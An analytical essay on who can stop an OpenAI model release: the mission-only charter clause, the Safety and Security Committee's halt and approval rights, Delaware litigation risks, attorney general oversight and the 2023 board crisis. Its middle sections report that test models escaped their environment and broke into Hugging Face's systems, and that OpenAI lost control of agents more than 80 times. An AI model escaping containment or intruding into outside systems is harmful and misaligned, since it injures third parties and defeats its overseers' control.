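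Suppose OpenAI, rather than Fernhill, had built Heron, the model that can help an amateur attack a power grid, and that delaying its release by three months would cost $2 billion in revenue. An OpenAI Group director would have to ignore the shareholders' loss, and could vote for the delay without having to show that it would eventually profit investors.

A director could still raise the $2 billion as an argument about the mission. They might say that the money would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The clause probably allows both arguments, because they treat revenue as a means of benefiting humanity. It would stop a director from openly trading safety for profit, but not from supporting a quick launch in the sincere belief that the mission required it.

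The clause's effect also depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation. The clause expressly covers the actions and decisions of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so it certainly applies once that committee has acted on a model. If the committee has not acted, OpenAI Group's directors might treat the same launch as a commercial matter and go back to balancing shareholders' interests against the mission. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

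Investors cannot easily remove the clause. Not For Private Gain cites it as part of Article III, and the Foundation must approve any amendment to that article.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Fernhill Foundation could not order the company to stop a launch, but the OpenAI Foundation has largely solved that problem with a contract. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group and the Foundation must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The SSC can also require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release.

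An approval right and a right to halt have different effects when the committee is undecided. Suppose OpenAI Group plans to launch Heron on 15 March, and on the 14th the SSC is still waiting for test results. OpenAI Group has to wait if the launch needs the SSC's approval. But if the SSC has only a right to halt, the company can launch Heron the next morning unless the committee votes that night to stop it.

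The agreement contains both rights, and its text presumably determines how they interact. OpenAI must keep the approval right consistent with its practice before the restructuring. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 that requests for more data before a final review had delayed models, which suggests that launches wait for the committee.

Under the agreements with both states, the SSC can halt a model even when OpenAI's own safety policy would permit its release. That policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and calls for stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. The SSC's power matters because a threshold can cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. If Heron scored below the limit on every standard test but an outside researcher had used it to map the weak points of a real grid, the SSC could stop the launch on that evidence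 alone. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework to mention this power.

The committee gets some of its information through its chair, Kolter. He may not serve as a director of OpenAI Group, but he can observe all its board and committee meetings. He also receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety and security. If executives don't tell the directors about Heron, Kolter won't learn about it this way either.

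The Foundation has a broader right under a separate services agreement. OpenAI Group must give it reasonable access to research, models and employees without charge, and if the two sides disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the SSC could use this right to have its own experts test Heron, but it would first have to know that there was something to look for.

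### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The SSC contract is not public, so it is unclear whether the committee must act by a deadline, how many members must agree to a halt, whether OpenAI Group can appeal, or who can end the contract. The agreement with California forbids ending the services agreement without the Foundation's written consent but has no similar provision for the SSC contract. California's attorney general is entitled to copies of the SSC contract and any material amendments.

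OpenAI has also not published the 15 September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority. The memorandum quotes only the part that gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices in "model development and deployment".

That phrase covers work on a model long before its launch, but the explicit power to halt applies to releases. The difference became important in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Halting a release would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had not released the models. The SSC might have been able to stop the tests by requiring a halt as a "mitigation measure" or by refusing approval, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract and the resolution.

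### What the Foundation gains from a launch

Unlike the Fernhill Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation could lose a great deal of money by stopping a launch. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued its stake in OpenAI Group at about $130 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both organizations, says the stake helps the mission because the company's success pays for the Foundation's philanthropy.

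At the end of 2025 the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that this total makes it the largest charity in the United States. If delaying a release cut OpenAI Group's value by 1 percent, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on its equity, more than thirty times the $41 million it gave in grants in 2025.

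The Foundation's rights to further shares include a warrant, a contract that will give it more stock if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. The $130 billion valuation implied that the whole company was worth $500 billion. If the company issued no new shares, the Foundation would receive the extra stock only once the company was worth more than about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would receive under the warrant.

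Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. But OpenAI explains that the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires after 15 years. Reaching the target in 2030 would earn the Foundation nothing extra unless the price was still high enough in 2040. A three-month delay to one model would probably have little effect on the price by then, though a disaster might have a large one. The warrant would encourage the directors to rush releases mainly if they believed that a company that fell behind now could never catch up.

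The mission-only clause should keep the SSC from weighing this money in its decisions, because the Foundation is a stockholder and the committee may not consider stockholders' financial interests. But even an unselfish committee member could be attracted to the argument that a richer Foundation would cure more diseases.

### One disputed release, step by step

Suppose OpenAI's testers report on Heron on 1 March. The company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, decides that new filters are adequate. Executives propose to launch on 15 March. OpenAI Group's directors can legally stop the launch, but they may leave the decision to management.

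The SSC reads the report, doubts the filters and orders a halt on 10 March. The contract binds OpenAI Group to that decision even if its directors disagree. If executives launched anyway, the Foundation could sue, though a court might not act in time. The Foundation cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, but it could tell OpenAI Group's directors to do so and replace the directors if they refused.

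Executives who wanted to reverse the halt would do best to persuade the Foundation's board. The SSC is a committee of that board and gets its authority from a board resolution, which the board could normally amend. The Foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The agreement doesn't specify how many days, though it requires 21 for changes to Class N rights. If six of the ten Foundation directors favoured the launch, they might be able to narrow the SSC's powers or replace its members. They would still owe their duty to the mission, and would have to explain their actions to two attorneys general.

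Shareholders could retaliate less directly by trying to remove up to three OpenAI Group directors, but they would need the overwhelming majority worked out above, and the vote would not restart the launch. SSC members would keep their seats on the committee, because shareholders can remove directors only from OpenAI Group's board.

A lawsuit would also be difficult. Suing over the balancing duty requires a 2 percent stake, worth about $17 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Microsoft could easily meet that requirement, but it could not win just by showing that the directors had ignored its financial interests, because the charter requires them to do so on safety issues. It would have to argue that the halt was not really about safety, or that the directors had acted carelessly or in bad faith.

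Investors could instead refuse to provide more money, and employees could threaten to leave. Neither the Class N stock nor the SSC contract protects against that.

### Whether the rights would survive a stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It said then that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

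Altman was more cautious in September, telling Fortune that the company would not rush into an IPO (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Most recently, on 4 November, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he expected the company to be ready for one in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

If OpenAI went public, the Foundation would not automatically lose its rights over the board. It keeps them as long as it holds Class N stock, and the agreement with California makes no exception for a listed company. But companies usually rewrite their charters when they go public, and investment banks may argue that buyers will pay more for shares if the Foundation gives up some control. The Foundation would have to approve any change that specifically harmed its rights, and would have to give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of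 any material reduction in them. The danger is that it would agree, because a higher share price would also raise the value of its own stake.

The SSC's approval right depends on a contract rather than the charter, so it would normally also continue after a listing. The contract might contain a clause that ends or changes the right when the company goes public, but only OpenAI and the attorneys general can check. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N powers and the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing.

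Even if the Foundation kept all its rights, a stock market listing would change the pressure on the directors. Selling just under $100 billion of new shares at the March 2026 valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake from 22.3 to 20 percent. The stake needed to sue over the balancing duty would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. But removing directors by vote might become harder, because many small shareholders never vote and their uncast votes may count against removal.

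A listing would also make more of the structure public. OpenAI would have to publish its registration document before marketing the shares, and investors would expect the document to explain who can stop the company from selling its best model. OpenAI might also have to attach the SSC contract if it counted as material to the business.

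## Whether courts and attorneys general would uphold a safety halt

Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee halts Heron for six months, the delay costs OpenAI Group $4 billion in revenue, and investors sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The investors would probably lose, but no court has decided a case about a halted AI model, and one of their arguments raises a question about company charters that Delaware judges have not answered. If the committee instead cleared Heron and the model hurt people, hardly anyone could sue the Foundation for failing to stop it.

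### The claim that the directors neglected shareholders

The investors' best precedent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). eBay owned about 28 percent of Craigslist, a classified advertising site whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. They adopted a defensive plan to keep eBay from changing that culture, and the Court of Chancery struck it down. The court held that directors of a for-profit company could not use such a plan to protect a policy of deliberately not maximising the company's value for its shareholders.

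*eBay v. Newmark* is a weaker precedent than it looks because eBay challenged craigslist's anti-takeover plan but not its decision to keep most listings free. The business judgment rule would probably have protected that decision.

OpenAI Group's directors also have more protection than Craigslist's did, because their company is a public benefit corporation. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, investors would have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision that no sensible person would approve. A test report about attacks on power grids would be enough for a sensible person to approve a halt, and directors who had read it would probably count as informed.

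Investors could argue that OpenAI Group's directors had a conflict of interest and went along with the halt for the Foundation's sake. Nearly all of them also sit on the Foundation's board, and the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) that someone who sits on two boards owes full loyalty to each company. If a judge agreed with the investors, the directors would lose the protection of section 365 and might have to prove that the halt was fair to the company. Their best answer is the mission-only clause. If it is valid, it gives them the same goal on safety issues as the Foundation's directors, so their two duties do not conflict over Heron.

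Investors also face procedural obstacles beyond the minimum shareholding that section 367 requires for a suit over the balancing duty. Lost revenue is an injury to the company, so the claim belongs to the company, and its board normally decides whether to sue. To sue without the board's approval, investors must show that at least half of the directors, or five of OpenAI Group's nine, could not judge the matter impartially.

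Investors who won might not receive damages either. Delaware law lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under section 365(c), a director with no conflict who strikes the wrong balance has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise. A judge would also be very reluctant to order a company to release a model that its own safety committee considered dangerous. Investors would do better to challenge the rules behind the halt, because if a court struck down those rules, the directors could launch Heron themselves.

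The Court of Chancery's July 2026 ruling on public benefit directors helps the defence only a little, because it concerned a financing rather than a board's decision to give up revenue for safety.

### How far a charter can tell directors to ignore profit

Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter define and limit directors' powers as long as it does not contradict Delaware law. Judges have read this permission broadly. In *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004), the Court of Chancery upheld a charter that took away the board's statutory power to set the record date for a written consent.

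The mission-only clause is harder to defend. Under section 365(a), the directors of a public benefit corporation "shall" manage it in a way that balances three interests, and the clause excludes one of them, the shareholders' financial interest. Section 365(a) has no phrase allowing a charter to provide otherwise. OpenAI's charter relies on section 141(a), which does have such a phrase, but that section is mainly about who manages a company, and investors could argue that it does not change what the managers must consider.

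They could add that Delaware lets limited liability companies (LLCs) abolish fiduciary duties by contract but has never let corporations do so. OpenAI's for-profit business was an LLC until October 2025. Its operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, as Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in a May 2025 letter to the two attorneys general.

The defence would answer that the clause covers only safety and security, and that the board still balances all three interests across the business. A board can manage a company in a balanced way without weighing every interest in every decision. Also, investors who bought shares after the restructuring did so under a public charter that contained the clause.

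The May 2025 letter supports a broader view. Its signatories, including Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations, asked for a charter that put the mission above shareholders' interests on every subject, citing section 102(b)(1) as authority. The attorneys general obtained the narrower clause, which suggests that their lawyers thought it valid, though their opinion does not bind a judge. The narrower clause is probably valid, but a clause requiring directors to disregard shareholders in everything would be much more doubtful because it would eliminate the balancing duty.

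A court could uphold the halt even if it struck down the clause. The ordinary balancing duty would then apply, and an informed director with no conflict of interest could easily decide that the danger to a power grid outweighed six months of revenue. Careful directors would record that they would have made the same decision without the clause.

The clause matters more when OpenAI Group's directors would rather launch the model. Not For Private Gain explained that a director chosen by the nonprofit normally has the same duty to balance as one chosen by investors. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who put profit first, but their replacements would have the same facts and the same duty, and might feel obliged to make the same choice.

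### The claim that the board gave away its authority

Investors could also argue that OpenAI Group had no right to promise the final say on safety to a committee of its shareholder, the Foundation. This argument would have been a serious threat ten years ago, but a dispute over an investment bank has since led to a change in the law that favours the Foundation.

Moelis & Company signed an agreement just before it went public in 2014 that required its board to get the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of action, including appointing or removing senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery held that the approval rights were invalid because they covered so much that the board was no longer managing the company as section 141(a) requires. The judge added that the company could have achieved much the same result by putting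 the rights in its charter, for example by attaching them to a special class of share.

Many companies had similar agreements, and Delaware's legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024, lets a company promise a current or future shareholder by contract that it will not do certain things, or will not do them without the approval of a named person or body. The company must receive something in return that its board considers sufficient.

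The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* ruling in January 2026 because the pension fund had waited almost nine years to sue. The court held that the agreement was at most voidable, so a shareholder had to sue to set it aside within a reasonable time. It did not decide whether the agreement had violated section 141(a).

Both developments help the Foundation. It is a shareholder, the contract giving its committee an approval right dates from after August 2024, and section 122(18) describes contracts that require a named body to approve the company's actions. The contract also covers one subject, while Moelis's covered most of what a board does. Delaware judges often use three years as a guide to what counts as a reasonable time to sue. If OpenAI Group signed the contract when it restructured, an investor might have to challenge it by about October 2028.

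A contract under section 122(18) cannot include a term that would be illegal in the charter, so an investor could raise the section 365(a) argument again, this time against the contract. The section also leaves fiduciary duties in place, and investors could claim that the directors breached theirs by signing the contract, or by obeying it when they should have resisted. No court has decided whether a board may obey a safety veto that it sincerely believes is a mistake. The strongest argument for allowing it is that a veto would be useless if it bound only boards that already agreed with it.

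### The claim that the nonprofit abused its control

If OpenAI Group's directors decide to fight the halt and the Foundation replaces them, investors could then sue the Foundation itself, claiming that it used its power as a controlling stockholder to harm the other stockholders.

The leading case is *In re Sears Hometown* (2024). The investor Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown, a chain of shops. A committee of its board wanted to liquidate the largest part of the business. Lampert thought this would destroy value, so he used his votes to remove two directors and pass a bylaw that made liquidation much harder to approve.

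The Court of Chancery held that a controlling shareholder has no duty to vote for a change it dislikes. But when it uses its votes to change the status quo, as Lampert had, it may not knowingly or through gross negligence harm the company or the other shareholders. It must also act in good faith for a legitimate purpose and choose reasonable means. Lampert met this standard, but the court still ordered him to pay about $18 million because he later bought out the other shareholders at an unfair price.

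Under this rule the Foundation could safely vote its ordinary shares against removing a director who supported the halt, since that keeps the board as it is. Replacing OpenAI Group's directors would change the board, so the Foundation would have to justify it. Its position would be more awkward than that of Lampert, who believed he was saving the shareholders money. The Foundation would know that the halt was costing them $4 billion, and investors would call that knowing harm.

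The Foundation could reply that harm means something different in a company whose charter puts the mission first on safety. It is hard to see how enforcing that charter could wrong the people who invested under it. This is a good argument, but no court has ruled on it, and *Sears Hometown* concerned an ordinary company. Since a 2025 change to section 144, the Foundation would not owe damages for gross negligence alone, although a judge could still reinstate the old directors.

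Motive would matter a great deal. Conrad Black controlled the newspaper publisher Hollinger International through a parent company that held about 30 percent of the shares but about 73 percent of the votes. After an internal investigation found improper payments to Black and others, he agreed to let the publisher look for buyers and other options. He then secretly arranged to sell the parent company. When the directors set up a committee to respond, he used his votes to pass bylaws that abolished it and required every director's agreement for important decisions.

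In *Hollinger v. Black* (2004), the court found that Delaware's statutes allowed such bylaws but struck them down because Black had used them to protect his own disloyalty. The Delaware Supreme Court agreed the following year. So a Foundation with every formal right it needs could still lose if investors found messages showing that it had used Heron as a pretext to remove a chief executive. *Hollinger* would not help the investors much if the messages instead showed concern about power grids.

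### If the nonprofit lets a dangerous model out

Now suppose the committee reads the same report, accepts the new filters and allows the launch. An amateur then uses Heron to black out a city. Several groups might want to hold the Foundation or OpenAI Group responsible.

| Who might sue | What they could claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| People the blackout hurt | Compensation for their injuries | They must prove that Heron caused the harm, and cannot enforce the Foundation's mission |
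| OpenAI Group's shareholders | The directors ignored a known danger, or failed to balance interests | Any damages normally go to the company |
| A Foundation director who voted against the launch | The other directors betrayed the mission | Delaware does not let directors of business corporations sue in the company's name, and might treat a nonprofit's directors the same way |
| A past donor | The Foundation misused the gift | The donor must show a right to enforce the mission, and must sue in time |
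| A state attorney general | The Foundation broke charity law or its agreement with the state | Judges defer to a charity's directors |

The table omits the public because the Foundation's mission is to benefit all of humanity. If every beneficiary of a charity could enforce its purpose, anyone on earth could sue the Foundation over any release, and it would spend its money on litigation. The law therefore gives enforcement mainly to the attorney general. California also lets individual directors sue, and lets the attorney general authorise a private person to do so, but it wrote those rules for nonprofits incorporated in California, and the Foundation is incorporated in Delaware.

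Shareholders can sometimes sue directors for failing to monitor safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed an investor to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety, even though the court considered food safety central to the business. OpenAI has a safety committee, so its investors would probably have to show that directors knew of a serious warning and ignored it, and an honest misjudgment of the model's safety filters would not be enough.

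### What Musk v. Altman settled

Elon Musk made the best-known attempt by a donor to enforce a nonprofit's mission. He co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, and later accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. He asked for Altman's removal from the board, an end to the company's for-profit status, and hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

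After a three-week trial, the nine jurors found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the verdict was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

The claim for breach of charitable trust had a three-year time limit. The Daily Journal noted that the judge had earlier refused to dismiss the case on this ground because Musk offered a version of events that put the claims within that limit. The jury did not believe his version, and its finding also defeated the claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach.

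Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). He would have to overturn the finding on timing to revive the claims.

The case therefore settled very little about enforcing a nonprofit's mission. It left open whether Musk's gifts had created a trust that he could enforce, and whether OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI's lawyers said the gifts came with no conditions. Even a complete victory for Musk would have addressed OpenAI's structure and its founders' gains, not how a court should judge a decision to release a model.

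The verdict does not stop California's attorney general from raising the same questions, because the attorney general was not a party and California law gives the state ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, cannot bring such a suit itself, so it wrote to the attorney general. During the trial it asked the office to revisit its 2025 deal with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

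Later that month the coalition asked for an investigation of OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and of whether OpenAI had withheld details from the state, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. Withholding details could have legal consequences, because California agreed not to oppose the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts.

### What the attorneys general can do

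California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general supervises charities incorporated in Delaware. Either office can demand documents and ask a court to order directors to follow the charity's mission, repay money they misused or, in serious cases, leave the board.

Not For Private Gain argues that these powers apply to release decisions, so the attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission. That is probably right in principle, but commercial reasons are hard to prove. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court said that judges should not second-guess a charity's directors any more than they would a business's. Under that standard,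 an attorney general who merely thought the committee had misjudged Heron would lose.

Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to make the committee put the reasons for its decisions in writing. The agreement with the California Attorney General does not require this, but it does give the state regular meetings. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations.

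None of this happens fast enough to affect a release. The agreement doesn't require anyone to notify the attorney general before a launch, or when the committee decides not to stop one. If OpenAI Group's executives met the attorney general's staff in February and launched Heron on 15 March, the next regular meeting might not take place until May. The state could call an earlier meeting, but only if it had heard that something was wrong.

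The 21-day notice rule works better against an attempt to weaken the Foundation. A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. on a Friday counts from the next business day, so if OpenAI sent a complete notice on the evening of Friday 5 March, the 21 days would start on Monday 8 March and the Foundation could not agree to the change before 29 March. The attorney general could use those three weeks to ask a judge to block the change.

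Disputes over the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It sets no fines, and its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. If OpenAI Group broke a promise, the state's simplest course under the agreement would be to make the Foundation use its own rights against the company. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can end it alone. But both attorneys general are elected, and a successor could take less interest in OpenAI than the officials who negotiated the terms.

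### California's 2026 inquiry and lawsuit

The first big test of this oversight came from a model that OpenAI had not released. After OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to the company about the attack. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena.

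On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

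The California Attorney General's Office describes that cooperation differently. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is true, the state did not get the facts it wanted even by subpoena, after a year in which it had been promised meetings and timely information.

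Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither claim depends on OpenAI having a nonprofit parent, so California does not have to prove that the Foundation's directors betrayed their mission. The suit will therefore probably not produce a ruling on what the Foundation owes the public when its safety committee fails to act.

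The suit could still affect releases. A court order to stop unsafe testing would bind OpenAI Group whatever its shareholders or the Foundation wanted, and a company that cannot test a model will struggle to launch it. But Bonta filed the suit about four months after the attack, which is long enough for OpenAI to launch several models.

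## How a board with full legal power can lose: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Investors could not vote to reverse the decision, and no court or attorney general stepped in. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The directors had about as much formal control as the law can give, so they must have lost for some reason other than a lack of legal power.

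### How to measure effective power

Formal control over a release is a legal right, but effective power is a matter of degree. One way to measure it is to take all the releases that a board would stop if it knew everything the company's testers know, and ask what share of them stay stopped for as long as the board wants. That share is a product of three probabilities:

Effective power = P(the board learns of the danger in time) × P(it orders a halt and the staff obey, once it knows) × P(nobody reverses the halt, once it is in force)

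Suppose that at Fernhill AI these are 80, 90 and 50 percent. These invented numbers multiply to 36 percent, so out of 100 dangerous launches that Fernhill's directors had the full legal right to stop, they would stop 36 and keep them stopped.

### When managers know more than the board

A well-known economic model shows how a lack of information weakens a board. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. One of their examples is a board and its managers. In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none, and at first neither knows which projects are good. Each tries to find out, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

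An informed superior picks the project it prefers. An uninformed one follows an informed subordinate, because choosing blindly would be worse. In the simplest version, the subordinate's favourite project is also the superior's with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to the superior. If neither knows anything, no project goes ahead. If the superior's favourite project is worth B and finding out costs g(E), the superior can expect a payoff of

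EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Fernhill's board has the legal right to make every release decision, but its managers could in effect make most of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the board learns the facts about a proposed release for itself 20 percent of the time, its managers know them 90 percent of the time, and the two would agree on what to do 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 decisions, the board makes 20 on its own knowledge. In 72 of the other 80, the managers know the facts and the board approves what they recommend, so the managers in effect decide. The board would have made the same choice in about 50 of those 72 cases and a different one in about 22. In the remaining 8, nobody knows enough to act.

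A board that trusts its managers has less reason to check on them. In the model, the benefit of finding out is proportional to 1 − eα, which is 0.37 in this example but only 0.145 if the board expects to agree with its managers 95 percent of the time. If that trust is misplaced, the board will be slow to discover it. Aghion and Tirole also show that superiors investigate less when they have many matters to supervise or little time to decide. Part-time directors with two weeks to judge Heron would have both problems.

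Giving a board a veto can reduce how much its managers tell it. In the model, managers volunteer information only if they would do better under a well-informed board than by keeping their chance to decide for themselves. If Fernhill's managers get 60 percent of what they want when the board chooses, and know the facts 90 percent of the time, they do better by keeping quiet, although they would talk more freely to a board that could not overrule them.

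The conclusion that uninformed boards follow their managers depends on the stakes, however. Suppose a launch the board would approve of is worth 1 and a launch it would have stopped is worth −2. If there is a 70 percent chance that the launch is one the board would approve of, approving blindly is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, slightly better than doing nothing. If the bad launch is worth −10, approving blindly is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, and the board should refuse. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge this in a footnote, where an uninformed superior withholds approval until the subordinate rules out the harmful option with evidence the superior can verify.

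A board that fears catastrophe can therefore cite its own ignorance as a reason to block a release. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes a veto over new models that OpenAI's nonprofit could use this way, provided it knows beforehand that a launch is coming.

### What the directors had not heard about

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board in 2022, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026). She saw screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to The Verge's trial coverage (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

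Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers, who joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, had answered an earlier version of this account for OpenAI in May 2024. They pointed out that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That is a fair defence of the launch, but a weaker defence of not telling the board. Fan and Nguyen note that more than 100 million people signed up within two months, so what managers had treated as a minor experiment became the company's most important product.

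In another release, Microsoft offered a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to testimony from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Campbell thought the model posed no great risk but wanted the company to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. The article lists the release among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal. The release also shows a gap in the directors' formal control, because they could give orders to OpenAI but not to a partner that already had the model.

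The most serious testimony concerned the internal safety review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether that was true, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the *New Yorker*, and reports that Murati called the discrepancy a "misalignment" between the two men.

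David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept a release without safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was a paid witness for Musk and had to assume that Musk's version of the facts was true (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But the principle is sound, because a board that judges its managers only by results will not object to a skipped review until one causes harm.

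Altman disputed that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" with the current board. The jury decided the case on timing, so no court has ruled on which account is right.

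### From the vote to the return

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three others had left earlier in the year, which reduced the majority needed to remove Altman from five votes to four. The bylaws let a majority act in writing, without a meeting or any warning.

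Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and spent about that long gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he confirmed that he sent a 52-page memo to the independent directors but not to the full board, which included Altman and Brockman. Much of the material came from Murati.

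On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) gives this date, though most accounts of the dismissal begin a day later.

On Friday the directors told Altman he was fired a few minutes before they announced it publicly. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned as president the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company had no warning, though it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI.

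By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the directors were discussing it. Microsoft prepared in case the talks failed. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar, it had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues.

Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The directors refused to reinstate Altman and hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video service Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged that night. When Altman asked how things were going, Murati answered that they were "directionally very bad" and hoped that Nadella could help undo the decision.

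Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. The same day, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Counts differ slightly, but a common one is 745 of 770. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, also signed.

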